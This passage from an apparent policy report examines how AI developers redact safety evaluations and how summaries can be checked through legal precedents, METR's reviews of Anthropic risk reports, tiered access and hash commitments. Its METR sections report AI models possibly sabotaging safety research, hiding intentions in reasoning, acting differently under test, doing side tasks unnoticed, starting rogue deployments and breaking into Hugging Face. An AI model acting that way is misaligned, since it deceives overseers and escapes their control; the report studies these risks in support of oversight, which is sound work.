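The effect of relaxing review is harder to measure. Companies listed on US stock markets must publish their important contracts. Until April 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of one had to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), justify the omission and supply the full text. The SEC then let companies make most of these redactions without asking. They must mark each gap, and at first they could redact only terms that were not material to investors and whose release would probably cause competitive harm. The SEC later replaced the competitive harm condition with a looser requirement that the company treat this type of information as private. SEC staff can still ask to see the full text.

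A rise in contract redactions after the SEC stopped requiring prior approval in 2019 wouldn't show how many needless redactions the requirement had prevented. Some companies may have published real secrets before then because requesting approval cost too much in lawyers' fees, and their extra redactions would be legitimate. To separate those from the needless ones, a researcher would have to read the hidden text. The SEC stopped routinely collecting that text when it dropped prior approval, and so lost most of its evidence about what companies were trying to hide.

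California's SB 53 puts AI developers in much the same position as these companies: developers redact first, explain briefly, and keep the original in case the Attorney General asks for it. The law would be stronger if it included the SEC's ban on redacting anything material. A developer could then redact its test questions but not the finding that its model had outperformed the experts.

### Botulinum type H

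None of these reviews dealt with information that could kill large numbers of people, a problem biologists have faced more directly. In 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department described a strain of botulism bacteria from a sick infant. The strain seemed to produce an eighth type of botulinum toxin, which they named type H. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and in their tests the existing antitoxins did not work well against this one. Barash and Arnon therefore published the discovery but withheld the toxin's gene sequence until a treatment was available.

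By 2015, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere had shown that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. The antitoxin against type A neutralised it, and the mixture doctors already gave to patients contained that antitoxin.

The decision to withhold the sequence had depended on the claim that no available treatment worked, which other laboratories could not easily check without the sequence or a sample of the strain. So the secrecy probably delayed the research that showed it was unnecessary. The original decision was still defensible. If Barash and Arnon had been right, the sequence might have helped a skilled laboratory make a poison that doctors couldn't treat, which would have been much worse than a two-year delay. They had also disclosed the existence and character of the finding, so other scientists knew what to ask for.

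They might have done better to send the strain to several outside laboratories at once. An AI developer can be in a similar position when its model gives an alarming answer about a toxin, because the developer may not know whether the answer is correct. It could ask a government laboratory to check before deciding to keep the result secret for years.

### The H5N1 papers

In the H5N1 dispute, the experts who had advised withholding research details changed their minds before the research was published. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board urged *Science* and *Nature* to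 publish the teams' conclusions without the mutations or detailed methods.

In March 2012 the board read revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised text made clearer that ferrets had not died after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. Officials had also told the board that the mutations could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in birds. Nobody had set up a workable way to send the redacted details only to the scientists who needed them. Both papers came out in full by June.

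The temporary secrecy delayed flu researchers by some months, and its benefit is unknown. Nobody has traced an attack to the papers, but that is weak evidence that they were safe to publish, since misuse might take many years or never come to light. Six members of the board still thought that publishing all of Fouchier's paper was wrong. The case shows that careful experts can disagree about the same manuscript, but not which side was right.

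It does show a practical weakness in the first recommendation. Redaction made sense only if public health laboratories could still get the details, but the board recommended it before there was a system for giving them access. A developer should decide who may see the full version of an evaluation before it withholds anything, or it will keep the details from people working on defences as well as from attackers.

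### The case for caution

A reviewer who finds that most secrets were needless has not shown that the policy behind them was wrong. Let p be the chance that publishing something leads to a disaster that secrecy would have prevented, H the damage from that disaster, and C the cost of keeping the secret. Secrecy is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If the disaster would be 10,000 times as harmful as keeping one secret, then secrecy is justified whenever it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster. Suppose 5,000 results are withheld, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing such a disaster. Withholding them would be a good policy because, on average, it would prevent one disaster while doing half as much harm as that disaster would. A critic could still describe the policy as 99.98% needless, since on average 4,999 of the 5,000 secrets would prevent nothing.

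Publication is also irreversible, because a developer can release a withheld result later but can't recall a working protocol once people have copied it. The formula therefore understates the value of waiting when someone is likely to learn more about the danger soon, as with type H.

These are strong arguments, and the review statistics don't rebut them, because EPA and the classification panel count releases and denials but not disasters avoided. Their weakness is that the holder of the secret usually chooses p and H, and can justify hiding anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe, much as an agency can with the mosaic argument. The formula also leaves out the possibility that secrecy raises p or H, for example by keeping doctors from learning that they need a new antitoxin.

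The argument is also limited to hazardous content, and developers withhold much else. Irreversibility is a reason to withhold a laboratory protocol, but hardly a reason to withhold the number of questions in the test or whether the safeguards were on. Several remedies could reduce that kind of secrecy without making anyone publish a protocol.

### Stating the harm

The easiest remedy is to require developers to state a harm for each redaction, as US agencies must under the foreseeable-harm test. A developer would have to write down who could misuse the hidden material and how. Some would probably be unable to name a harm and would publish the material.

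On its own, the requirement to give reasons tends to end in stock phrases. EPA's 608 identical sentences came from the reviewer, not the companies, which suggests that both sides need to give reasons. Even the guides that tell US officials what to classify are often poorly reasoned. ISOO inspected nine of them in 2024 and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide.

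A list of forbidden reasons for withholding information would also help. US officials may not classify information to hide violations of the law, inefficiency or error, to avoid embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An AI developer could adopt all but the last of these rules unchanged. Trade secrets are a legitimate reason for some redactions, but the developer could promise never to label those redactions as safety measures.

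### An appeal route

An appeal lets someone without a stake in the secret reject a bad reason for withholding it. The classification panel shows that this can work even when most of the judges come from secretive agencies, but also that an appeal system can fail by being too slow. At the 2024 rate of 14 decisions a year, the panel would need more than eighty years to decide the roughly 1,200 appeals then pending. It closed another 44 without a decision that year and received 34 new ones. A new AI model may be out of date within a year, so a decision that takes ten years would be useless to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

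The panel's rulings have also done little to change agencies' later decisions. Agencies had to "consider" the rulings, but Unredacted found it hard to tell whether they did, and LLRX blamed the lack of written opinions explaining the panel's reasoning. If each ruling affects only one document, the same dispute will recur.

New rules from ISOO (2026) are meant to fix both problems. Agencies now have 60 days to send the panel what it needs or explain the delay, and must update their classification guides after each relevant ruling. The panel can also send a case back to an agency that never answered the original request. That may shorten the queue, but it gives another year to an agency that has already missed a one-year deadline. The rules date from August, so it is too early to judge them.

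An appeal body for AI evaluations would need short deadlines and rulings that apply to whole types of material, such as answer keys or refusal rates. It should also review some entries at random, as EPA does with every fourth submission. People can appeal only against secrets they know and care about, so appeals alone would leave the entries that look least important unchecked, and a developer could learn to make its worst results look unimportant.

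### A cost for unjustified claims

A chemical company has little to lose, apart from the paperwork, by claiming confidentiality. If the claim fails, the company has to accept disclosure, as it would have without the claim. Wilkey saw the same incentive among federal agencies in *Vaughn v. Rosen*.

Fining developers for needless redactions is risky where the information might be dangerous. A developer unsure about a virology result might publish it to avoid a fine, and that mistake would be far worse than one needless redaction. It seems better to penalise developers for giving a false reason or no reason, but not for honest misjudgements. A regulator could also check more often. If it normally examines a quarter of a developer's redactions, it could examine all of them for a year after rejecting several. This would barely affect careful developers. Careless ones would lose time and privacy,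 but would never have to publish something they sincerely believed to be hazardous.

### Expiry dates and events

Expiry dates require the holder, rather than anyone else, to act if information is to stay secret. The first chemical confidentiality claims reached their ten-year limit in June 2026. To extend a claim, a company must apply at least 30 days before it expires and justify it again, according to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026). If it doesn't, EPA may publish the information without further warning. For a chemical's identity, the ten years run from the first approved claim, and later submissions about the same chemical don't restart that period. An AI register would need the same rule, or a developer could renew its secrecy by running the same test on each new model.

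EPA reviews every extension request, not just a quarter of them, so its workload could become heavy. According to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, the agency expects the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. If EPA falls behind, it will keep the information secret until it finishes its review, as it told companies in its *TSCA CBI Claims Expiration Webinar* (2026). That default would be right for a pathogen protocol, but it also lets an overworked reviewer keep an ordinary trade secret hidden longer by doing nothing.

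A fixed publication date suits a software flaw because the danger usually shrinks on a fairly predictable schedule. Once the vendor releases a patch, more users install it each week, and after a few months an attacker who learns the details will find fewer targets. Publication also helps other programmers avoid the mistake. The schedule has to be longer for equipment that people rarely update, such as power station controls, but the danger still falls as people replace the old systems.

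Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, so a method for making a virus more contagious doesn't get safer with age. It may become more dangerous as laboratory equipment gets cheaper and AI models get better at explaining difficult steps. Vaccines and treatments can reduce the danger, but no one can say when they will arrive. If such a method became public automatically after ten years, it might come out when it is most dangerous. The date should instead trigger a review in which the developer has to justify continued secrecy, and the method should stay secret until the review ends. The rest of the entry can still follow a fixed schedule. For example, a developer could publish the exact score and the number of questions after two years but keep the questions secret.

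Some events should also trigger a review, such as the arrival of a working defence (like the antitoxin for type H) or publication elsewhere. Publication elsewhere is a reason to disclose, but not a conclusive one. US agencies do not treat a leaked secret as declassified, because official confirmation can show an adversary that the leak was accurate. But once the information is more than 25 years old, an official who wants to keep it classified after a leak must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. AI developers could apply that rule from the first day. They would also need to name someone to watch for these events, because with only a yearly review, a result could stay secret needlessly until December after a defence appeared in January.

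## Checking a summary through people who see the withheld material

A developer's summary can give a harm and a review date for every redaction and still contain false entries. Someone who has read the withheld material can tell readers whether the entries are true. US judges have checked government secrets this way for decades, and since 2025 some AI developers have let outsiders read unredacted safety reports and publish an opinion on them. Readers then have to trust the outsider instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the outsider saw enough to find a problem and was free to report it.

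### What a reviewer can confirm

Suppose a reviewer examines BIO-07, the invented test of Heron 4, and signs a statement that reads, "We have examined this evaluation and are satisfied." The developer could cite that statement as support for any of the four claims in this table.

| Claim | What the reviewer has to examine | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test took place | Dated logs of the test runs | The entry may describe the test badly |
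| The entry is accurate | The questions, answers, scores and original test plan | The developer may have left other tests off the register |
| The redactions are justified | Each hidden passage and the reason for hiding it | The evidence may be too weak for the conclusion |
| The safety conclusion follows | Everything behind the release decision, including unlisted tests | The tests may have missed the danger |

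Checking the claims also takes different skills. Anyone careful can confirm from dated logs that a test took place. It takes a virologist to judge whether a hidden passage would help someone grow a virus, and someone experienced in testing models to judge whether the developer tried hard enough to get a high score. A useful statement from a reviewer would name which claims it covers and which it doesn't, because a company can easily quote a narrow confirmation as a verdict on safety.

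The reviewer and the developer have to agree on terms before the review starts. In a strong arrangement, a regulator or an independent board chooses the reviewer, who can ask for any record, including a list of every test run on the model. Both sides agree which questions the reviewer will answer. The developer may cut dangerous details from the reviewer's statement but can't change or remove its opinions, and the public receives the reviewer's own text with each cut marked. In a weak arrangement, the developer chooses the reviewer, selects the documents, edits the result and publishes one favourable sentence. The developer could truthfully write "outside experts reviewed our findings" in either case.

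### How judges inspect secret records

Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read disputed records in private, which lawyers call in camera review. Congress spelled out this power in 1974, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not inspect classified records to see whether they were properly classified. Private review can uncover a lot, as Browning's reading of the Lennon files and Carney's reading of the FBI's surveillance records show. But a judge who reads alone hears no one argue for release, as Wilkey pointed out in *Vaughn*, and seldom has time to read thousands of pages.

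A court can have a special master, an outside expert appointed for one case, read much of the withheld material. In the 1980s The Washington Post requested the Pentagon's records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the trial judge appointed a lawyer with a security clearance to review them. The government objected, but the D.C. Circuit allowed the appointment in 1988. The master was to pick a sample and set out the arguments for and against releasing it, and the judge would decide.

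The special advocates in the British control-order cases argued for the suspects' side. They have complained for years about the limits on talking to suspects and about having little practical chance to call their own experts. An AI register could use similar advocates and avoid some of these handicaps. Before opening the file on a biology test, the advocate could ask outside scientists what they would want to know about any such test, then use their questions to challenge the developer's summary.

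Judges have more formal power over agencies than they tend to use. They decide afresh whether a record is exempt from disclosure. But according to the Department of Justice's litigation guide, they presume that officials make sworn statements in good faith, and a requester can't overcome this presumption with speculation. In national security cases, they give those statements "substantial weight" because judges lack the expertise to second-guess them. A requester who merely disagrees about the danger of disclosure will usually lose if the agency has described that danger in detail.

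The legal scholar Margaret Kwoka argued in 2013 that such habits amount to the deference Congress had tried to rule out. Studies have found that agencies win roughly 90% of these cases. Agencies often release records they can't defend once someone sues, leaving judges to rule only on the rest, so the figure doesn't prove that judges are too lenient. Still, the classification appeals panel, whose members work with secrets professionally, released three-quarters of the documents it judged, at least in part. The two rates aren't really comparable, because the panel and the courts see very different documents. But people who know a subject may be harder to convince that releasing a document would cause harm, which is a reason to have specialists rather than generalists read AI tests.

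### Checking a sample of entries

A reviewer who can't read everything can read a random sample. In *Bonner v. Department of State* (1991), the D.C. Circuit accepted sampling to test an agency's claims about a large number of documents, provided the sample was representative. The State Department had released more material from some of the sampled documents during the lawsuit, and it argued that those documents no longer mattered. The court disagreed because the sampled documents represented all the unsampled ones, so the judge had to ask whether the department had been wrong to withhold that material in the first place. If it had been wrong too often, the department would have to reconsider the rest.

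A reviewer who checks a sample of entries from a register should likewise count errors in the version that existed before the sample was selected. Otherwise, a developer that learns which entries the reviewer picked could quietly correct them, and the sample would look more accurate than the register as a whole.

The number of checks depends on how common errors are. If a share e of the entries is wrong, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − e. In a large register, n checks all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one wrong entry is

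1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With a tenth of the entries wrong, 22 checks give 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, and 29 checks give about 95%.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

A small register needs somewhat fewer. If 4 of 40 entries are wrong, 17 checks are enough for a 90% chance.

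These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every error they see. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs 59 checks instead of 29, the same as if errors were half as common. Random checks are also likely to miss a single important error. If a register of 200 entries contains one dangerous falsehood, 29 checks have a 14.5% chance of including it. It would be better to check every entry that decided a release and sample the others.

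Sampling entries from the register cannot reveal a test the developer never listed. To find one, the reviewer has to start from records outside the register, as financial auditors do when they trace receipts to the accounts to check for omissions. The reviewer could pick test runs at random from the developer's computing logs and look for each one in the register. In the earlier example of ten biological tests, this check might reveal the tenth.

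### Attestations

Under STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer should leave out any detail that is too hazardous to publish, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the model report. This statement, called an attestation, confirms that the third party has seen the withheld material and found stated claims about it accurate. STREAM marks the criteria most likely to require attestations. Developers may also use them for any other detail if they reasonably believe that publishing it would be against the public interest.

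An attestation for BIO-07 might read: "We read every question and answer and recalculated the scores. The entry describes them correctly. We did not ask what other biological tests the developer ran, and we take no view on whether Heron 4 is safe to release." The last sentence makes the statement less impressive, but it shows readers what they still have to judge for themselves.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

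The longest public record of this kind of checking comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Two of those reports dealt with the risk of sabotage, such as a model acting on its own to tamper with safety research or hide flaws in computer code. These two reports covered much more than one test, but METR had read passages that its readers could not, which is the problem an attestation has to solve.

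For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, an internal team's draft critique, sample data from its tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were true, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of them affected its disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were small, justified and marked where they occurred.

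Only some of the withheld material affected METR's assessment, mainly estimates of how much more computation had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures but recommended summarising them, and Anthropic added a public note that it had shared an estimate. METR had no direct way to verify the estimate. A reviewer who reads a withheld document sees the developer's claims in full, but some of those claims also need checking.

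METR learned more by asking questions than by reading the redacted material. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, one of which concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Training that penalises a model for revealing bad intentions there might teach it to hide them. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This information was not among the redactions, so METR would not have found it by reading them.

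METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, to check whether they agreed. It had completed only one interview by publication and found no substantial inconsistency. The public got the list of questions but not Anthropic's answers.

### Sound redactions and weak arguments

The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found the reasons for them broadly sound and corrected two of the labels. One passage hidden as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Another, hidden for public safety, was also hidden to protect Anthropic's own security. METR thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. This review is close to what a judge does with a Vaughn index. METR also told readers that the hidden text had little influence on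 its conclusions.

METR's objections were to the unredacted argument. It thought Anthropic had not examined closely enough the possibility that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. It also thought a small staff survey was poor evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities. A reader who learned only that the redactions were justified would have missed most of what METR said.

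Anthropic published a high score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

The staff survey came up again in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate scientific research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five had first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had followed up with each. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had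 never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The other 15 had only put the chance below 50%, the lowest option on the form, which falls well short of ruling out the ability.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the report. It agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of automated research. It had given a similar reason for its confidence about sabotage. A reviewer working before a release would not have evidence from public use and would have to rely much more on the developer's own evidence.

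Each time, Anthropic planned corrections after reading METR's criticisms. METR (2026) published two versions of its sabotage review, one of the report it originally received and one of the revised draft, and recommended the first to readers. The May review also came in two versions. *Bonner* required the same of the State Department. If METR had published only the later versions, readers would have learned that Anthropic's report had improved, but not how often the company's unreviewed work contains mistakes.

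METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out information that Anthropic had shared only in correspondence. The section on automated research relied heavily on non-public evidence but had no redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not review the parts of the same risk report about chemical and biological weapons, and it acknowledged lacking expertise in those subjects and in cybersecurity. Its reviews are a good model for checking withheld evaluations, but they don't cover the tests that developers have the strongest reasons to withhold.

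### When the developer redacts most of the evidence

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most intrusive assessment so far, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Such a speed-up matters for safety because dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone has prepared for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

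METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers its conclusion but only part of the supporting evidence. Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is both commercial and safety-related, since slowing rivals protects Anthropic's lead and might also slow a dangerous race. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

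METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which served as a rough index by category, written by METR rather than Anthropic. METR admitted that a few redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

The visible figures support a wide range of estimates. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The withheld evidence didn't settle the matter either, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is this ambiguous,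 readers depend on the reviewer's judgement as well as its honesty, and a second reviewer with the same access might reach a different estimate.

The same project uncovered a slanted summary. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

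The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so a rule against false statements would hardly apply to it. But it left out how close a judgment this was and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little basis for that view.

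### Who can change or stop the review

The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal, even with the same company.

| Subject of METR's work | What METR saw | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to its questions, one staff interview | Review before publication; no changes |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redactions and a general veto; METR reworded one minor point |
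| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal critique | Redactions and a general veto; no redactions |
| Four companies' internal AI agents, early 2026 | Their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and non-public information | Redactions and a right to leave silently, but no approval of the public report |
| Speed-up at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redactions, which METR could disclose |

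A company's veto over publishing reviews is dangerous even if the company never uses it. If it can stop unfavourable reviews, the published ones will be too favourable on average, for the same reason that voluntary test results are. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had been vetoed. METR has said it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

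METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the opposite arrangement in its study of four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not block the public report, but each could have left the project without anyone outside knowing. The report does not mark some of the supporting details that the companies cut, because METR noted redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR found that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

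METR wrote that it accepted such terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this had affected the project's design and some of its judgement calls. It seldom contested redactions, sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of access would have less reason to make these compromises, since no company could punish it by refusing to take part next time.

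Shared drafting is another risk. For a test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) wrote the first summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the text that appeared in the system card. METR disclosed this process, but readers couldn't see which sentences Anthropic had changed. Publishing both drafts, with only hazardous or confidential details removed, would solve this problem with little effort.

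### Government testers

Governments can supply some of what METR lacks, including biologists and security experts with clearances. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute published results for five leading models, identified by colour instead of name, so readers learned what current models could do but not which companies made them. Later that year it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its US counterpart. The UK institute has said from the start that its tests are not meant to declare any model safe, which is sensible because a few weeks of testing can't support such a claim.

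Both joint reports did fairly well in Staufer and colleagues' survey of 20 evaluation reports, averaging 1.25 out of 2 for openness, against 0.86 for all 20. But they scored zero for explaining how the developer chose the testers and who paid for the work, as did the survey's other five reports by outside testers, three of which came from METR. METR now explains its terms in much more detail. Readers need the same detail from a government, because it may want to attract AI companies or use their models for defence.

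A government can also check a result without disclosing what it found. The US centre has reportedly stopped publishing but can still test, though a developer can't publish an attestation that the centre won't sign. Even a short statement can help, as Britain's confirmation of the December cryptographic discovery did. A government institute could make such statements routine by agreeing to answer a few fixed questions about each withheld test it sees, whether or not the answers favour the developer.

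### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its reviews. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it does take model access and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Refusing money removes one source of pressure, but a private reviewer still needs the company's permission to evaluate an unreleased model.

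Unpaid review is also hard to expand. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, and few people can judge both a virology protocol and the methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Many of those people have worked for a developer or would like to.

The six companies in the White House accord will instead hire auditors, who don't have to publish their findings. Paid firms could employ more people than METR, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid those auditors from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80%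 less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI test. But AI companies could adopt all the changes together. They would pay into a common fund, someone else would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the checks. An internal body might choose the reviewer instead, provided it uses its power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, noted with some disapproval that it had not done so.

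### Tiered access and the risk of leaks

Biologists have tried letting many qualified people see the material instead of relying on one reviewer. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that they often got past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. The team had worked with the makers of that software on a fix, but the full data could still have helped someone evade screening. So the team published the main findings and placed the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva.

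IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Scientists apply for access, explain what they want the material for and, if approved, sign an agreement on its use. Under the arrangement, material can be released if it stops being hazardous, or transferred to another organisation if IBBIS can no longer look after it. The advisory board in the H5N1 dispute had no such system when it recommended redaction.

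Tiered access would suit some withheld AI evaluations. Several teams could repeat the analysis and disagree with one another, and the developer wouldn't decide who got access. The scheme would still require trust, because approved scientists can't publish the details that support their criticism, and whoever runs it could favour well-known institutions. A trade secret would also be harder to share this way than a toxin sequence, since many qualified readers work for competitors.

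Each additional reviewer could leak the material or lose it to a hacker. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. With fifty reviewers, it is almost 40%. A secrecy agreement makes reviewers less likely to talk but does little to prevent theft, and one that is too broad can stop them from warning the public.

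Reading the material on the developer's premises avoids making copies. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described working this way at OpenAI for six days in total after its models broke into Hugging Face. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Six days is short for an incident involving many agents, and a developer that hosts the reviewers also controls how long they have. Limiting access to a few readers in a secure room may be right for a working pathogen protocol. Test scores and refusal rates could go to far more people, because leaking them would mostly embarrass the developer.

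## Checking a summary through cryptography and secure hardware

Every person who reads a withheld test could leak it. A developer can use cryptography and secure hardware to prove some claims about a test while showing it to fewer people, or to nobody. It can prove that it has not changed a report since June, or that a particular model produced a particular score, but not that the test measured anything dangerous.

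### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns any file into a short code. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows how to work back from the code to the file, or how to find two files with the same code. A developer could use one to commit itself to the full report on BIO-07, the invented biology test, in five steps:

1. It writes the full report, with every question, answer and score.
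2. It adds a long random number, say 256 bits, to the file.
3. It runs the file through the hash function, which produces a code of 64 characters.
4. It publishes the code in the test's public entry, where outsiders can record the date on which they saw it.
5. Later, it gives the file and the random number to a reviewer or the public, who can hash them again and compare the codes.

If the codes match, the developer has not altered the report since it published the code.

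The random number prevents guessing. If the developer hashed only the score, as a whole percentage, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities in under a second and see which code matched. Adding a 20-bit random number would raise the possibilities to about 106 million, which an ordinary computer could still try within minutes. A 256-bit random number would create more possibilities than any computer could try.

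The same attack works on a long report if the developer commits to it without a random number and later publishes everything except the score. Readers can then try each of the 101 possible scores until the code matches. Hashing each field separately, with its own random number, is safer. It also lets the developer reveal the date and the model while keeping the questions secret.

A developer could also cheat by committing to several files. It could publish 101 codes, one for each possible score, and later open only the one it liked. Each test therefore needs exactly one commitment, and the developer should have to explain any commitment it never opens.

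### Anthropic's commitments to unpatched software flaws

Anthropic already uses hashes for software flaws that its models find. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding them. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks instead of the details. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They warned in a footnote that the files "could be empty", since the hashes prove nothing about their contents.

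On 17 July, Anthropic still listed all 15 hashes without their documents. This did not break the promise for any flaw reported in April, since the deadline for one reported on the day of the post was 20 August. But one hash covered a flaw that had become public on the day of the post, and Anthropic had still not released its report on that flaw three months later.

Anthropic has opened dozens of later commitments. It started a public ledger in May and had listed 7,349 hashes there by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating once it has told the software's maintainers about the flaw. When the time allowed for a fix runs out, it names the project and publishes the text it hashed. One opened entry describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let attackers forge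 the certificates that prove a website's identity.

The hashed text includes Claude's original severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly revise it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An AI developer could hash its danger threshold too, so that it couldn't quietly move the threshold after seeing the score.

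The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. Only an outsider's copy can prove that a hash existed by a certain day. The ledger went about three months after its launch without an update. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first totals to a public mailing list the day after the launch, which gives outsiders a dated record of the totals but not of each hash.

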